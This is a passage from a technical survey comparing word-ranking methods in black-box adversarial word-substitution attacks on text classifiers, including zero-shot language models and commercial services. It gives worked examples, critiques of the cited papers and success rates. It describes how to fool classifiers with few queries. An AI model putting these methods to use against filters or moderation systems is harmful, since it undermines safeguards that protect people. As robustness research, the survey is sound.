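Adding attention to hashing cut queries by 19% and slightly raised the success rate. Attention itself takes no queries, so the gain must come from a better word ranking. This suggests that knowledge of which words matter in business reviews carries over to film reviews.

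It is puzzling that the attention-only ranking used more queries than a random order, since neither should query the target and the attack changed fewer words with attention. The paper credits hashing with removing near-duplicates, so the attention-only version may still have tested every synonym while ranking. A random order used the fewest queries of all, but the attack failed more often and changed almost twice as many words.

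An attacker could take the same idea further with an explainer, a model that learns to mark the important words of a text in one pass. The attacker would train it on labelled texts from a related domain, then use its scores in place of queries. Most of the effort would go into getting the labelled data and training the explainer. The main drawback is that its scores would miss whatever is specific to the target or its domain. For example, "predictable" is a complaint about a thriller but may be praise for a plumber, and an explainer trained on reviews of local businesses wouldn't learn this difference. The experiment with borrowed attention supports this approach only in part, because the combination that worked best also queried the target about each word's synonyms.

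### Learning from earlier attacks

*A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* uses a logistic regression that learns from what worked in earlier attacks. The program updates the regression as it attacks more texts and ranks the words of each later text by their coefficients, so the ranking soon needs no queries of its own.

The table separates this learned ranking from the paper's other idea, a shortcut for choosing synonyms. If a swap lowers the target model's confidence a lot, the program records the direction from the old word to the new one in the embedding space. For the next word, it tests only synonyms that lie in a similar direction. The target model is BERT on IMDB.

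| Attack | Accuracy after the attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| With the learned ranking | 12.1% | 8.7% | 430 |
| With the synonym shortcut | 11.2% | 4.2% | 829 |
| With both | 13.4% | 6.1% | 404 |

The learned ranking saves 704 of the original 1,134 queries. Removal scoring used only about 215 of those 1,134, so the other 489 or so saved must come from testing fewer replacements, even though the attack changes more words. This is probably because the regression ranks words with useful replacements higher, whereas removal scoring doesn't measure whether a word has any. Each word has up to 50 candidates, so skipping ten words without useful replacements can save up to 500 queries, more than twice what removal scoring uses.

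The coefficient for a word is the same in every text, so this method ignores context, as CRank does. It also depends on attacking many similar texts. The experiments used 1,000 from each dataset, and an attacker with only one text would have nothing to learn from. Combining both ideas gave a smaller reduction in queries on other datasets, from 827 to 471 on Yelp and from 357 to 188 on AG News. On AG News, the share of words changed rose from 22.0% to 26.6%.

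In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) attack sentiment classifiers using a dictionary of word substitutions that tend to change the label, which they build from prior data. In the running example, an entry might pair "perfect" with "spotless". The attacker looks up which words of a new text have entries, and so chooses a word and its replacement in a single step.

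The attack took 27.49 queries on average and succeeded on 99.70% of texts. It used over 30% fewer queries than its closest competitor, and fewer than removal scoring needs just to rank the words of an average news item. This average estimates well how many queries each text needs if the attacker already has a dictionary, but one with a single text would first have to build the dictionary. The dictionary also records substitutions that worked in other sentences, and a substitution that flips the label of one review may have no effect in another.

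### Ranking on surrogate models

An attacker can also rank words using a surrogate model and query it without limit. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses several surrogates because nobody knows beforehand which one most resembles the target. After removing a word, it calculates each surrogate's margin, which is the probability of the correct class minus that of the strongest rival. It then takes a weighted sum of these margins and treats the word as important if the sum is low.

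Suppose two surrogates have weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Without "perfect", their margins are 0.2 and −0.4, so the weighted sum is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.02. Without "actor", their margins are 0.9 and 0.8, and the sum is 0.87. "Perfect" ranks first because removing it leaves the smaller sum. The program repeats the attack with several sets of weights, chosen to differ as much as possible, and each set produces a different group of altered texts.

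Liu and colleagues criticise TextFooler because removing a word changes the context and so distorts the score, but their own ranking also removes words and has the same weakness. To compensate, their program first changes more words than the rules finally allow. It then restores original words one at a time, each time choosing the one that leaves the surrogates' confidence in the correct class lowest. This can undo changes to words that were mistakenly ranked too high. Running this correction on surrogates takes only computation and avoids the many queries it would need on the target model.

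The program also chooses the order of replacement partly at random, favouring words with high scores, so that its results vary. Liu and colleagues first rescale the scores to spread them apart, but their printed formula brings them closer together, probably because the exponent lacks a minus sign. For example, if the scores span 0.003, the formula multiplies them by 0.01.

The target receives only the few altered texts that the program rates most likely to work, and the attack counts as a success if any of them fools it. Liu and colleagues report higher success rates with fewer queries than earlier methods on four datasets and two commercial services, from Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud. The attacker must first obtain or train several classifiers for the same task.

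Surrogates score each word in context, which most stored scores don't, but their scores may not match the target's. Li and colleagues tested this with TextBugger by generating altered IMDB reviews on three models of their own and sending them to five other classifiers. The attacks succeeded on 87% to 95% of reviews against those three models, but the other five misclassified only 14.5% to 31.4% of the altered reviews.

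That test is harder than a test of rankings alone, because both the choice of words and the choice of replacements had to transfer. An attacker who can make some queries could rank the words on a surrogate and test the replacements on the target. The ranking would then take no queries to the target, however long the text, and ranking errors would waste some queries but would not by themselves decide whether the attack succeeds. Because the attacker has full access to the surrogate, the ranking could even use gradients, and it could use confidence scores when the target returns only a label.

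## Ranking words when the model returns only a label

With label-only access, a word's removal score is 1 if removing the word changes the predicted class and 0 otherwise. Nearly every score is 0. Pham and colleagues' deletion tests suggest that a 20-word film-review sentence has, on average, fewer than one word whose removal changes the label.

Suppose a classifier scores the ten-word review "A brilliant and wonderful film with a truly moving ending" by giving 3 points for "brilliant", 2 each for "wonderful" and "moving", and none for the other words. It labels a text positive if the total is above 2.5, and its confidence in "positive" is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the total minus 2.5.

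| Words deleted | Points left | Label | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | positive | 0.989 |
| brilliant | 4 | positive | 0.818 |
| wonderful | 5 | positive | 0.924 |
| moving | 5 | positive | 0.924 |
| Any other single word | 7 | positive | 0.989 |
| wonderful, moving | 3 | positive | 0.622 |
| brilliant, wonderful | 2 | negative | 0.378 |
| brilliant, moving | 2 | negative | 0.378 |

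An attacker who sees confidences can learn from single deletions that "brilliant" matters most, but one who sees only labels gets ten scores of zero because no single deletion flips the label. Deleting pairs would help, since both pairs that flip the label contain "brilliant", but ten words make 45 pairs to query and a 215-word review makes 23,005.

### Masking random sets of words

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LimeAttack*, mask several random words in each query, so that the label changes more often. They then fit a linear model that predicts the label from the words left visible, as the explanation method LIME does. If v_i is 1 when word i is visible and 0 when it is masked, the model is

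g(v) = θ_0 + θ_1 v_1 + … + θ_n v_n

and the program chooses the weights θ that minimise

Σ_s π_s × (y_s − g(v_s))² + Ω(θ)

Here y_s is 1 if the target model keeps its original label on masked text s and 0 otherwise. The factor π_s is meant to give more influence to texts that resemble the original, and Ω penalises the number of non-zero weights. The weight θ_i becomes the importance score of word i.

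In the ten-word review only three words affect the label, so eight masked texts cover every case that matters.

| brilliant | wonderful | moving | Points | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | visible | 7 | 1 |
| visible | visible | masked | 5 | 1 |
| visible | masked | visible | 5 | 1 |
| visible | masked | masked | 3 | 1 |
| masked | visible | visible | 4 | 1 |
| masked | visible | masked | 2 | 0 |
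| masked | masked | visible | 2 | 0 |
| masked | masked | masked | 0 | 0 |

If every text has equal influence and there is no penalty, each word's weight is the average y when the word is visible minus the average y when it is masked. The weight is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for "brilliant" and 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 for both "wonderful" and "moving", which ranks the words correctly using only the labels.

A real attacker doesn't know which three words to vary. LimeAttack sends one masked text per token, so it would send ten randomly masked texts for this review, too few to determine ten weights and θ_0. Many sets of weights would fit the labels equally well, and the result would depend on the penalty. Even a simple comparison of averages would be unreliable. If the program masks each word half the time, it compares about five labels with another five, and chance typically shifts the difference by about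 0.3, more than the true weight of "wonderful". "Film" could therefore easily rank above it. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 would take about 94 texts.

LIME normally fits class probabilities, which carry more information than labels, and uses 5,000 samples per text by default, according to Mardaoui and Garreau's *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020). They prove that the weights settle close to fixed values once there are enough samples. The number their proof requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the distinct words multiplies it by more than 500. Fewer samples may well be enough in practice, but one per word is far fewer than the theorem requires.

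Zhu and colleagues' formula for π_s also seems to contain an error. It uses cosine similarity where LIME uses a distance, which would give the texts closest to the original the least influence. With their width of 25, all the factors would lie between 0.998 and 1, so the weighting would have almost no effect, even without the reversal. LIME's code also uses 25 but first multiplies the distance by 100, so a text with half its distinct words removed counts about half as much as the original.

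### What the fitted ranking adds to an attack

LimeAttack's ranking uses one masked text per token, so it takes as many queries as removal scoring, and that number grows in proportion to the length of the text. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a 36-word question about basketball, the attack took 39 queries to find that replacing "basketball" with "basketballs" was enough to change the label. Three earlier label-only attacks, which start by swapping words at random, each needed six queries.

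Most of the experiments allow 100 queries. Yahoo questions average 151 words, so the sampling rule would use all 100 before the attack tested a replacement. The program presumably takes fewer samples on long texts, or succeeds mainly on short ones.

LimeAttack could change at most 10% of the words, with 50 candidates for each. Against BERT it succeeded on 29.2% of film-review sentences (changing 5.9% of the words), 14.6% of AG News items (2.9%) and 37.4% of Yahoo questions (3.8%). The best of four earlier label-only attacks was 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points behind. The ranking's contribution is clearer in a test with 1,000 queries, where the attack succeeded on 30.1% of film-review sentences with a random word order and 39.3% with the fitted order. On SST-2, another set of film-review sentences, the rates were 32.1% and 36.5%. The fitted order also used slightly fewer queries in total, including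 those for the masked texts.

If no synonym flips the label, the attacker also can't tell which one came closest. LimeAttack therefore keeps ten altered texts at each step. About a third are the most similar to the original, a third are the least similar, and the rest are chosen at random. Keeping only the most similar texts lowered the success rate from 39.3% to 35.8%.

Zhu and colleagues also attacked language models that classified 100 film-review sentences without task-specific training. With 100 queries per text, the attack succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-3 and 25% of the time against ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), changing about 5% of the words. Both models are now old, and with only 100 texts, each rate could easily be off by several points.

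### Starting from a text that already fools the model

Changing one word is much more likely to flip the label when the text is near the boundary between classes. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore first replaces words at random until the model gives a wrong label, then estimates which words matter.

Suppose the program has replaced "brilliant", "wonderful" and "moving" in the ten-word review with words that earn no points, so the label is negative. Restoring only "brilliant" raises the total to 3 and makes the label positive again, while restoring only "wonderful" raises it to 2 and leaves the label negative. One query per word is therefore enough to distinguish two words that gave the same label when the attacker deleted them from the original.

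TextHacker keeps a table with an entry for every original word and every candidate replacement, all starting at zero. After changing a word in the altered text, it updates two entries:

- If the label is still wrong, the new word gains 0.5 and the word it replaced loses 1.
- If the correct label returns, the new word loses 0.5 and the word it replaced gains 1.

A position's total therefore falls by 0.5 when the change makes no difference and rises by 0.5 when it undoes the attack. In the example, the position of "brilliant" ends at 0.5 and that of "wonderful" at −0.5. The program picks positions to change back with probability proportional to 1 − σ(total), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It would now pick "wonderful" 1.6 times as often as "brilliant". The sigmoid keeps a few early rewards from dominating the search.

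These scores are coarse because the program may change up to five words in one query, and every changed word gets the same reward, whichever was responsible. The scores also measure a word's effect in the altered text, so they depend on which words have already been restored. Restoring "moving" after "wonderful" brings the total to 4 and flips the label, but restoring "moving" first would not have flipped it.

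Yu and colleagues allowed 2,000 queries, four synonyms per word and changes to at most 25% of the words. Against BERT, TextHacker succeeded on 81.5% of full film reviews, 73.1% of film-review sentences and 63.2% of AG News items, changing 3.4%, 11.4% and 11.9% of the words respectively. Without the table of learned word importance, the same search still succeeded on 79.6% of the full reviews but changed 6.2% of the words, so the table did little for the success rate but nearly halved the share of words changed. Against Amazon's sentiment service, TextHacker succeeded on 15 of 20 reviews and two other label-only attacks succeeded on 13 each, too small a difference to mean much.

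LBA, the 2026 attack by Guo and colleagues, also starts from a randomly altered text. It scores each position by how often changing it has coincided with a wrong label, and combines this score with measures of meaning and fluency to choose which altered texts to query. A position can score high even if changing it does not affect the label, because the text may already fool the model for other reasons. TextHacker would lower that position's score. On film-review sentences, adding the position score to the meaning and fluency measures raised the share of queried texts that fooled BERT from 21.8% to 28.8% and cut the share of words changed from 16.6% to 14.0%.

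Guo and colleagues started all their label-only attacks with the same random method, so the attacks have identical success rates and differ only in the quality of their texts. With 50 queries, every attack fooled BERT on 90.7% of film-review sentences. LBA changed 14.0% of the words, and the others changed 21.6% to 31.0%. With the same budget, LBA fooled Llama 2 on 89.6% of the sentences and a version of GPT-4o on 71.7%, changing 14.9% and 19.8% of the words. These rates look much higher than LimeAttack's mainly because LBA had no 10% limit on changed words. In a small test, 10 volunteers gave the original label to only 70.4% of LBA's altered sentences, so some of the successful attacks probably changed the meaning.

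### Words that hold the prediction in place

Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, object that LimeAttack scores each word separately and so misses words that matter in combination. Their attack looks for a pivot set, a small group of words that keeps the label the same whatever happens to the rest. For a set S, they define the retention precision

p_S = probability that the label stays the same when the words in S stay and random other words become unknown-word tokens

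and look for the smallest S whose retention precision is probably at least 0.85.

For example, the program could keep one or more words of the ten-word review and mask each of the others half the time. Keeping "brilliant" guarantees at least 3 points, so its retention precision is 1. Keeping only "wonderful" or only "moving" gives 0.75, and keeping only "film" gives 0.625, the same as keeping nothing. But keeping "wonderful" and "moving" together guarantees 4 points, so the pair has a retention precision of 1.

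PivotAttack builds the set one word at a time, always adding the word that gives the highest estimate. Each estimate takes several queries, and PivotAttack allocates them with a bandit algorithm, which gives more samples to options whose ranking is still in doubt and stops sampling those that are clearly worse. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it added "great" first, but the estimate fell short of the threshold, so it added "character". PivotAttack then replaces the words in the set with synonyms and, if queries remain, moves on to the other words in order of their estimates.

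Deleting a set of words that is enough to keep the label doesn't always change the label. "Brilliant" alone qualifies as a pivot set in the ten-word review, but deleting it leaves 4 points and a positive label, so the attacker still has to find "wonderful" or "moving". When the same evidence appears in several places, any one of them can be enough to keep the label, and the attacker must alter them all.

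The search also has to work with very few samples. PivotAttack may use up to 80 of its 100 queries to find the set, and it starts with five samples per estimate. If it drew those separately for each word, an 18-word sentence would need 90 samples before the bandit could compare anything. Liang and colleagues describe the estimates as rigorous, but they set the error tolerance to 0.9 and the failure probability to 0.85. These settings guarantee only that, with a probability of at least 15%, the chosen set's retention precision is no more than 0.9 below the best available. That guarantee is very weak, so the method has to be judged on its results.

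The table gives success rates with 100 queries per text. "Zero-shot" models classify from a prompt without training on the task.

| Target | Film-review sentences: PivotAttack | LimeAttack | Yelp: PivotAttack | LimeAttack | Yahoo: PivotAttack | LimeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5% | 40.1% | 9.7% | 7.2% | 39.7% | 36.6% |
| Gemma 3 (1B), zero-shot | 62.2% | 51.2% | 39.8% | 38.6% | 88.7% | 84.1% |
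| Qwen2.5 (1.5B), zero-shot | 44.1% | 43.1% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 93.5% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B), fine-tuned | 32.1% | 30.0% | 3.9% | 3.7% | 46.2% | 41.3% |

PivotAttack did better in every cell, though often by only a point or two. It changed 4.8% to 6.4% of the words in the film-review sentences, 0.6% to 1.6% on Yelp and 1.0% to 1.9% on Yahoo. The highest rates are weak evidence of the attack's strength, because before the attack the zero-shot Qwen2.5 had classified only 23.7% of the Yahoo questions correctly, and Gemma 3 only 19.6%. When a model is right so rarely on ten classes, its correct answers are probably easy to change.

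Successful attacks on BERT changed about one word in a film-review sentence of average length and little more than one in a Yelp review. Most of them must therefore have swapped a single word, so the advantage can't come mainly from changing several interacting words at once. The sampling may instead find a better first word to change. When Liang and colleagues chose the pivot set at random, the success rate against a recurrent network fell from 50.6% to 46.0% on film-review sentences and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp reviews.

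Ten computer science students also judged which attack picked more reasonable words. In a review beginning "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm", PivotAttack picked "hard" and "resist", while LimeAttack picked "even" and "it". The students generally preferred PivotAttack's choices. Their preference is consistent with the noise expected in LimeAttack's weights, but a word that looks trivial to a person can still matter to a model.

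### Combining attacks that fail on different texts

OASIS, by Chen and colleagues, runs three existing label-only attacks in a fixed order on the same original text and doesn't add a new ranking method. It stops at the first acceptable result, and all three attacks share one query budget. If the attacks fail on different texts, a later one can succeed where an earlier one failed.

Chen and colleagues chose the order of attacks once, using BERT and 100 film-review sentences, and reused it for every other model and dataset. Seven attacks give 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ordered chains of three. An evolutionary search looked for chains with high success and few changed words, and a separate rule picked one that balanced the two. Chen and colleagues call testing every chain impractical, but a search that keeps 30 chains over ten generations may evaluate about as many.

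The selected chain starts with HQA-Attack, which improves a randomly altered text by estimating a good direction for each replacement. Next is VIWHard, which uses a network trained on a surrogate model to identify important words, and then TextHacker. The table gives success rates with 1,000 queries, at most 10% of the words changed and a required sentence similarity of 0.9.

| Target and texts | OASIS | Words changed by OASIS | HQA-Attack | VIWHard | TextHacker | LimeAttack |
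|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 44.8% | 6.9% | 43.8% | 25.8% | 15.1% | 31.6% |
| DistilBERT, Yahoo | 61.2% | 3.9% | 55.6% | 27.7% | 21.8% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5 zero-shot, SST-2 | 48.7% | 6.3% | 18.5% | 45.4% | 17.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 zero-shot, Yahoo | 51.5% | 2.2% | 18.7% | 38.5% | 14.2% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5 fine-tuned, SST-2 | 42.0% | 6.8% | 37.5% | 17.7% | 18.7% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 fine-tuned, Yahoo | 56.5% | 4.4% | 55.8% | 20.7% | 23.3% | 22.1% |

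The chain's lead over the best single attack is often small, but the best single attack changes with the target. LimeAttack and VIWHard, which rank the words of the original text, did well on the zero-shot model, while HQA-Attack did better on the models trained for the task. The chain is therefore a somewhat safer choice for an attacker who doesn't know how the target was built.

Success rates from different papers aren't comparable, even for the same attack. On Yahoo questions and zero-shot Qwen2.5, Liang and colleagues report 93.1% for TextHacker with 100 queries, while Chen and colleagues report 14.2% with 1,000. The similarity rule in OASIS may explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

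### Agreement with rankings from probabilities

With two classes, a label carries at most one bit of information. Ranking ten words fully takes log2(10!) = 21.8 bits, so ten labels can't determine the complete ranking, whichever queries the attacker chooses. Finding only the top word takes 3.3 bits, so a small sample of labels can still be useful.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the linear fit itself weakens the attack by giving it probabilities instead of only labels. On film-review sentences and BERT, the attack then did about as well as with removal scoring, but changed 17.4% of the words instead of 16.3%. Most of LimeAttack's loss must therefore come from having only labels. Without a query limit, LimeAttack succeeded on 47.6% of the sentences with 821 queries on average, and TextFooler on 46.5% with 51. Zhu and colleagues attribute the extra queries to the ranking, but one masked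 text per token accounts for only about 18 of them. LimeAttack presumably used the rest to test replacements without knowing which ones were close to working.

Yu and colleagues came closest to comparing the scores directly. For four texts, they drew TextHacker's table as a heatmap beside another that showed how far BERT's confidence fell when each candidate replaced the original word. They judged by eye that the two agreed on the most important words. The drop in confidence is a good standard for a substitution attack because it measures replacements, not deletions, but four examples without a correlation can't show how often the rankings agree. The evidence for the other label-only attacks is their success rates and how many words they change, which also depend on how each attack searches for replacements. With a local copy of the target, a researcher could compute both rankings for a thousand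 texts and report Kendall's tau.

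## Attack results under different ranking methods

Yoo and colleagues compared rankings by changing only the attack's search method and keeping the target models, texts, candidate replacements and rules the same. They attacked BERT and a recurrent network on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 film-review sentences, and BERT alone on 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset on whether one sentence follows from another. Replacements came from word embeddings, WordNet or HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings down into basic units. This gave 15 combinations of model, dataset and replacement source, all without a query limit.

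Each cell in the table shows the attack success rate against BERT, followed by the average number of queries per successful attack. Masking here means replacing a word with an unknown-word token, and the gradient score is the length of the loss gradient.

| Texts | Replacements | Masking | Deletion | Gradient | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Embeddings | 33.2% (187) | 33.7% (189) | 33.2% (55) | 29.9% (61) |
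| Yelp | HowNet | 92.3% (344) | 91.9% (364) | 77.6% (189) | 72.3% (279) |
| Yelp | WordNet | 55.3% (232) | 54.3% (238) | 53.7% (94) | 53.9% (118) |
| Film-review sentences | Embeddings | 17.8% (28) | 17.0% (29) | 19.8% (14) | 17.6% (12) |
| Film-review sentences | HowNet | 53.6% (58) | 53.6% (59) | 56.6% (46) | 48.8% (49) |
| Film-review sentences | WordNet | 55.6% (40) | 54.0% (40) | 53.4% (24) | 53.4% (24) |
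| SNLI | Embeddings | 19.3% (22) | 18.5% (22) | 18.8% (5) | 18.3% (5) |
| SNLI | HowNet | 85.1% (47) | 84.8% (47) | 68.4% (25) | 82.6% (30) |
| SNLI | WordNet | 47.3% (30) | 46.7% (30) | 46.9% (10) | 46.2% (11) |

When the substitutes came from embeddings or WordNet, the ranking method barely affected success. In those ten combinations, four of them on the recurrent network, success rates with masking and the gradient differed by at most 2.2 percentage points, and the random order was at most 3.3 points behind masking. A difference of 2 points on the film-review sentences corresponds to ten texts.

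The gaps were much larger with HowNet. Masking beat the gradient by 14.7 points on Yelp and 16.7 on SNLI, and by 5.2 and 4.4 points on the recurrent network. The gradient did better only on film-review sentences with BERT, by 3 points.

Roth and colleagues summarise the benchmark by saying that all the rankings performed similarly and that the gradient needed less computation. This summary is fair for embeddings and WordNet but omits the HowNet results. Yoo and colleagues write that masking and deletion did at least as well as the gradient in 12 of the 15 combinations. Their figures support this for masking, but deletion matched or beat the gradient in only 9 combinations.

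### Why final success is a weak test

With unlimited queries, an attack that ranks words badly still eventually reaches the important ones. Suppose that, on a 20-word sentence, the correct class's raw score is 4 higher than any other class's, and each word has five candidate replacements. Three words have replacements that reduce this lead, by 3, 2 and 1, and the reductions add together. No replacement for any other word reduces the lead.

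An attack that starts with the most useful word succeeds after trying two words, using at most 10 queries. An attack that uses the opposite order also succeeds, but it has to try all 20 words, using up to 100 queries, and it changes three words instead of two. If the attacker could change only two words, the opposite order would fail, because its first two useful changes reduce the lead by only 3.

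If the effects of replacements add up and each rule applies to one word at a time, a complete pass through the text produces the same altered text regardless of the order in which words are replaced. The order can therefore affect final success only if words interact or a rule applies to the whole text.

In Yoo and colleagues' embedding and HowNet attacks, the altered text had to stay above a minimum BERTScore, which measures how closely two texts match in BERT's internal representations. Each change uses up some of the permitted difference, so an attack that starts with unimportant words may have none left when it reaches the important ones. Judging by the query counts, HowNet seems to offer many more replacements than the strict embedding rules, so an attack with a poor ranking has more chances to use up the permitted difference on unimportant words. This is at best part of the explanation,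 because the WordNet attacks also had a whole-text similarity rule and showed only small gaps between ranking methods.

The SNLI result with HowNet is the hardest to explain. The gradient order did 14.2 points worse than a random one, and Yoo and colleagues give no reason for it. A gradient score doesn't depend on where the replacements come from, so the attack presumably used the same order with embeddings and WordNet, where it did slightly better than random. On the SNLI texts where every search method succeeded with HowNet, the gradient order also changed fewer words than the random order, 5.9% against 6.2%. The gradient ranking therefore doesn't seem to be worse than chance in general. Either it interacts badly with HowNet's replacements on some texts, or something else went wrong in that run.

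Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) argue in *Don't Search for a Search Method* that the benchmark's rules leave too little to search. When replacements come from embeddings, each must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word. The average word in that vocabulary has only 0.72 neighbours that close, and the other rules exclude some of those. Words with at least one such neighbour have 2.63 on average, which implies that only about 27% of the vocabulary has one. If ordinary sentences are similar, a 20-word sentence has about five words that the attack can change, and it can try them all quickly in any order.

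This also suggests an error in Yoo and colleagues' printed pseudocode, which ends the search at the first word without a permitted replacement. A search in random order would then usually stop almost immediately and do far worse than 17.6% on the film-review sentences. The program that produced the results probably skips such words.

Berger and colleagues also removed the rules on meaning and grammar, leaving up to 50 candidates per word. The table shows their results for BERT on film-review sentences.

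| Ranking | Success, strict rules | Words changed | Success, no rules | Words changed | Queries, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 17.8% | 11.8% | 99.6% | 16.6% | 154 |
| Deletion | 17.0% | 11.7% | 99.8% | 16.4% | 148 |
| Random order | 16.8% | 12.9% | 99.6% | 20.2% | 173 |

Success rates obscure the differences between ranking methods, because few words have any replacement under strict rules on replacements, and almost every attack succeeds without rules. An attack that chose both the order of words to attack and their replacements at random, with one try per word, fooled BERT on 11.5% of the sentences under strict rules and 68.3% without rules.

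An attack can succeed most of the time even when it starts with the words ranked least important. Li and colleagues tested BERT-Attack on sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, changing words in three different orders. Changing the highest-scoring words first lowered BERT's accuracy from 85.1% to 7.9%, a success rate of about 91%. The success rate was about 76% with a random order and 68% with the lowest-scoring words first. The share of words changed rose from 8.8% with the highest-scoring first to 12.2% with a random order and 15.0% with the lowest-scoring first.

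*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* reports a similar pattern for the ranking that combines borrowed attention with hashing. On Yelp, using this ranking instead of a random order raised the success rate from 87.3% to 92.6% and lowered the share of words changed from 15.0% to 9.8%. On MNLI, it raised the success rate from 88.8% to 95.1% and lowered the share of words changed from 14.3% to 9.6%.

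### Queries spent and words changed

The number of queries shows whether a ranking leads the attack to useful words early, once the queries used to produce the ranking are subtracted. The film-review sentences have about 20 words, so masking uses about 21 queries before it tests any replacement. Subtracting the ranking queries from Yoo and colleagues' averages for BERT leaves the following numbers of queries for testing replacements.

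| Replacements | Masking | Gradient | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 7 | 13 | 11 |
| HowNet | 37 | 45 | 48 |
| WordNet | 19 | 23 | 23 |

Masking apparently gave the best order, since the attack needed fewer tests. But the ranking took about 20 queries and saved only 4 to 11 compared with a random order.

In Berger and colleagues' attacks without rules, ranking words by masking saved more queries than it used. Masking changed 3.6 percentage points fewer of the words than a random order did, or about 0.7 fewer words per sentence, which saves 36 queries at 50 candidates per word. In total, masking took 154 queries, compared with 173 for the random order.

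Those totals are comparable because both attacks succeeded on nearly every text. When attacks fail more often, averages over successful attacks are misleading because each ranking succeeds on a different set of texts. Suppose two attacks both fool the model on an easy text with 20 queries, but only one also fools it on a hard text, with 200. The better attack then averages 110 queries and the worse one 20. In Yoo and colleagues' Yelp attacks on BERT with HowNet, masking's success rate was 20 percentage points higher than that of a random order. The additional texts it succeeded on were probably harder, which would raise its average query count.

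The same problem affects the share of words changed. *Breaking BERT* (2021) reports attacks on models that find names in text. The attacks change the words around a name. Without importance ranking, the full success rate fell from 37.3% to 9.5%, and the share of words changed fell from 13.8% to 6.9%. The unranked attack probably succeeded mainly on sentences where very few changes were enough, although *Breaking BERT* concludes that successful attacks needed fewer changes without the ranking.

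Yoo and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the share of words changed on only those texts that every search method had attacked successfully. The next table gives these shares for BERT. It includes PWWS and full greedy search, which both test replacements before choosing a word.

| Texts and replacements | Masking | Gradient | Random order | PWWS | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
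| Yelp, embeddings | 6.48% | 6.16% | 8.18% | 4.36% | 3.41% |
| Yelp, HowNet | 4.73% | 5.58% | 7.46% | 3.11% | 2.52% |
| Film-review sentences, embeddings | 9.42% | 8.61% | 10.10% | 7.36% | 7.25% |
| Film-review sentences, HowNet | 7.77% | 8.25% | 9.93% | 6.22% | 6.14% |
| SNLI, HowNet | 5.65% | 5.90% | 6.19% | 5.05% | 5.02% |

For BERT, attacks that ranked words by masking or by gradient changed fewer words than attacks that used a random order in all nine combinations. The masking attack changed fewer words than the gradient attack in seven of the nine, but never by more than 0.85 percentage points, or about one word in an average Yelp review. The difference was larger for the recurrent network on Yelp with HowNet, where the masking attack changed 3.51% of the words and the gradient attack 5.25%.

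These figures probably understate the differences between methods, because they exclude every text on which at least one method failed, including those where the attack succeeded with masking but failed with the gradient.

An attack can succeed much more often when its word order takes replacements into account, as it does in PWWS. On film-review sentences with HowNet, PWWS succeeded on 73.6% of texts, 20 percentage points more than masking. This gap is larger than the gap between masking and the gradient in any combination. But PWWS took 205 queries, compared with 58 for masking, and greedy search succeeded on 78.6% of texts with 214 queries. PWWS used more queries than greedy search in 8 of the 15 combinations, and greedy search had a success rate 2.5% higher on average. Yoo and colleagues therefore question whether PWWS is worth using.

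At the smallest query budgets, attacks that used the gradient or random order succeeded more often than those that used masking or deletion. At large budgets on Yelp and the film-review sentences, greedy search and beam search overtook all the single rankings.

On SNLI, the queries used for ranking did not improve the attack. With embeddings, greedy search averaged 7 queries and succeeded on 19.8% of the pairs, while ranking by masking averaged 22 and succeeded on 19.3%. When a text is short and few words have replacements, a black-box attacker can test every permitted swap with fewer queries than it takes to score every word.

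### When the attacker can change only a few words

Attack success is a better test of the ranking when the number of changes is limited, because a wasted change can then make the attack fail. In Ghosh and Rusert's attacks on IMDB reviews, BinarySelect nearly matched scoring every word by removal when the attack could change any number of words, but fell well behind when the limit was 15.

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler's word ranking by choosing words at random instead, while changing the same share of words. They then measured BERT's accuracy after the attack.

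| Texts | Before the attack | Removal ranking | Random choice | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% | 16.7% |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% | 22.0% |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% | 18.5% |

On the film-review sentences, the success rate was about 87% with the ranking and 21% without it. The gap is far larger than any between masking and a random order in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark. Part of the gap arises because the ranked attack could change as many words as it needed, while the random attack was then limited to the same share. A limit fixed in advance for both attacks would be fairer.

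In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) limited the attacker to changing one word. They attacked 100 Yelp reviews that all their models had classified correctly. One method replaced each word with a vector of zeros, picked the word for which this changed the output most, and tried words from the whole vocabulary in its place. Another picked a word by its attention weight, averaged over the heads of BERT's first layer, and replaced it in the same way.

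| How the attack chose the word | What it tried as a replacement | Recurrent network | BERT | BERT without pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing each word in turn | Any word | 79% | 52% | 53% |
| Highest attention | Any word | 62% | 17% | 35% |
| Lowest attention | Any word | 16% | 11% | 32% |
| Each word in text order | Synonyms | 27% | 6% | 15% |
| Random | One random word | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

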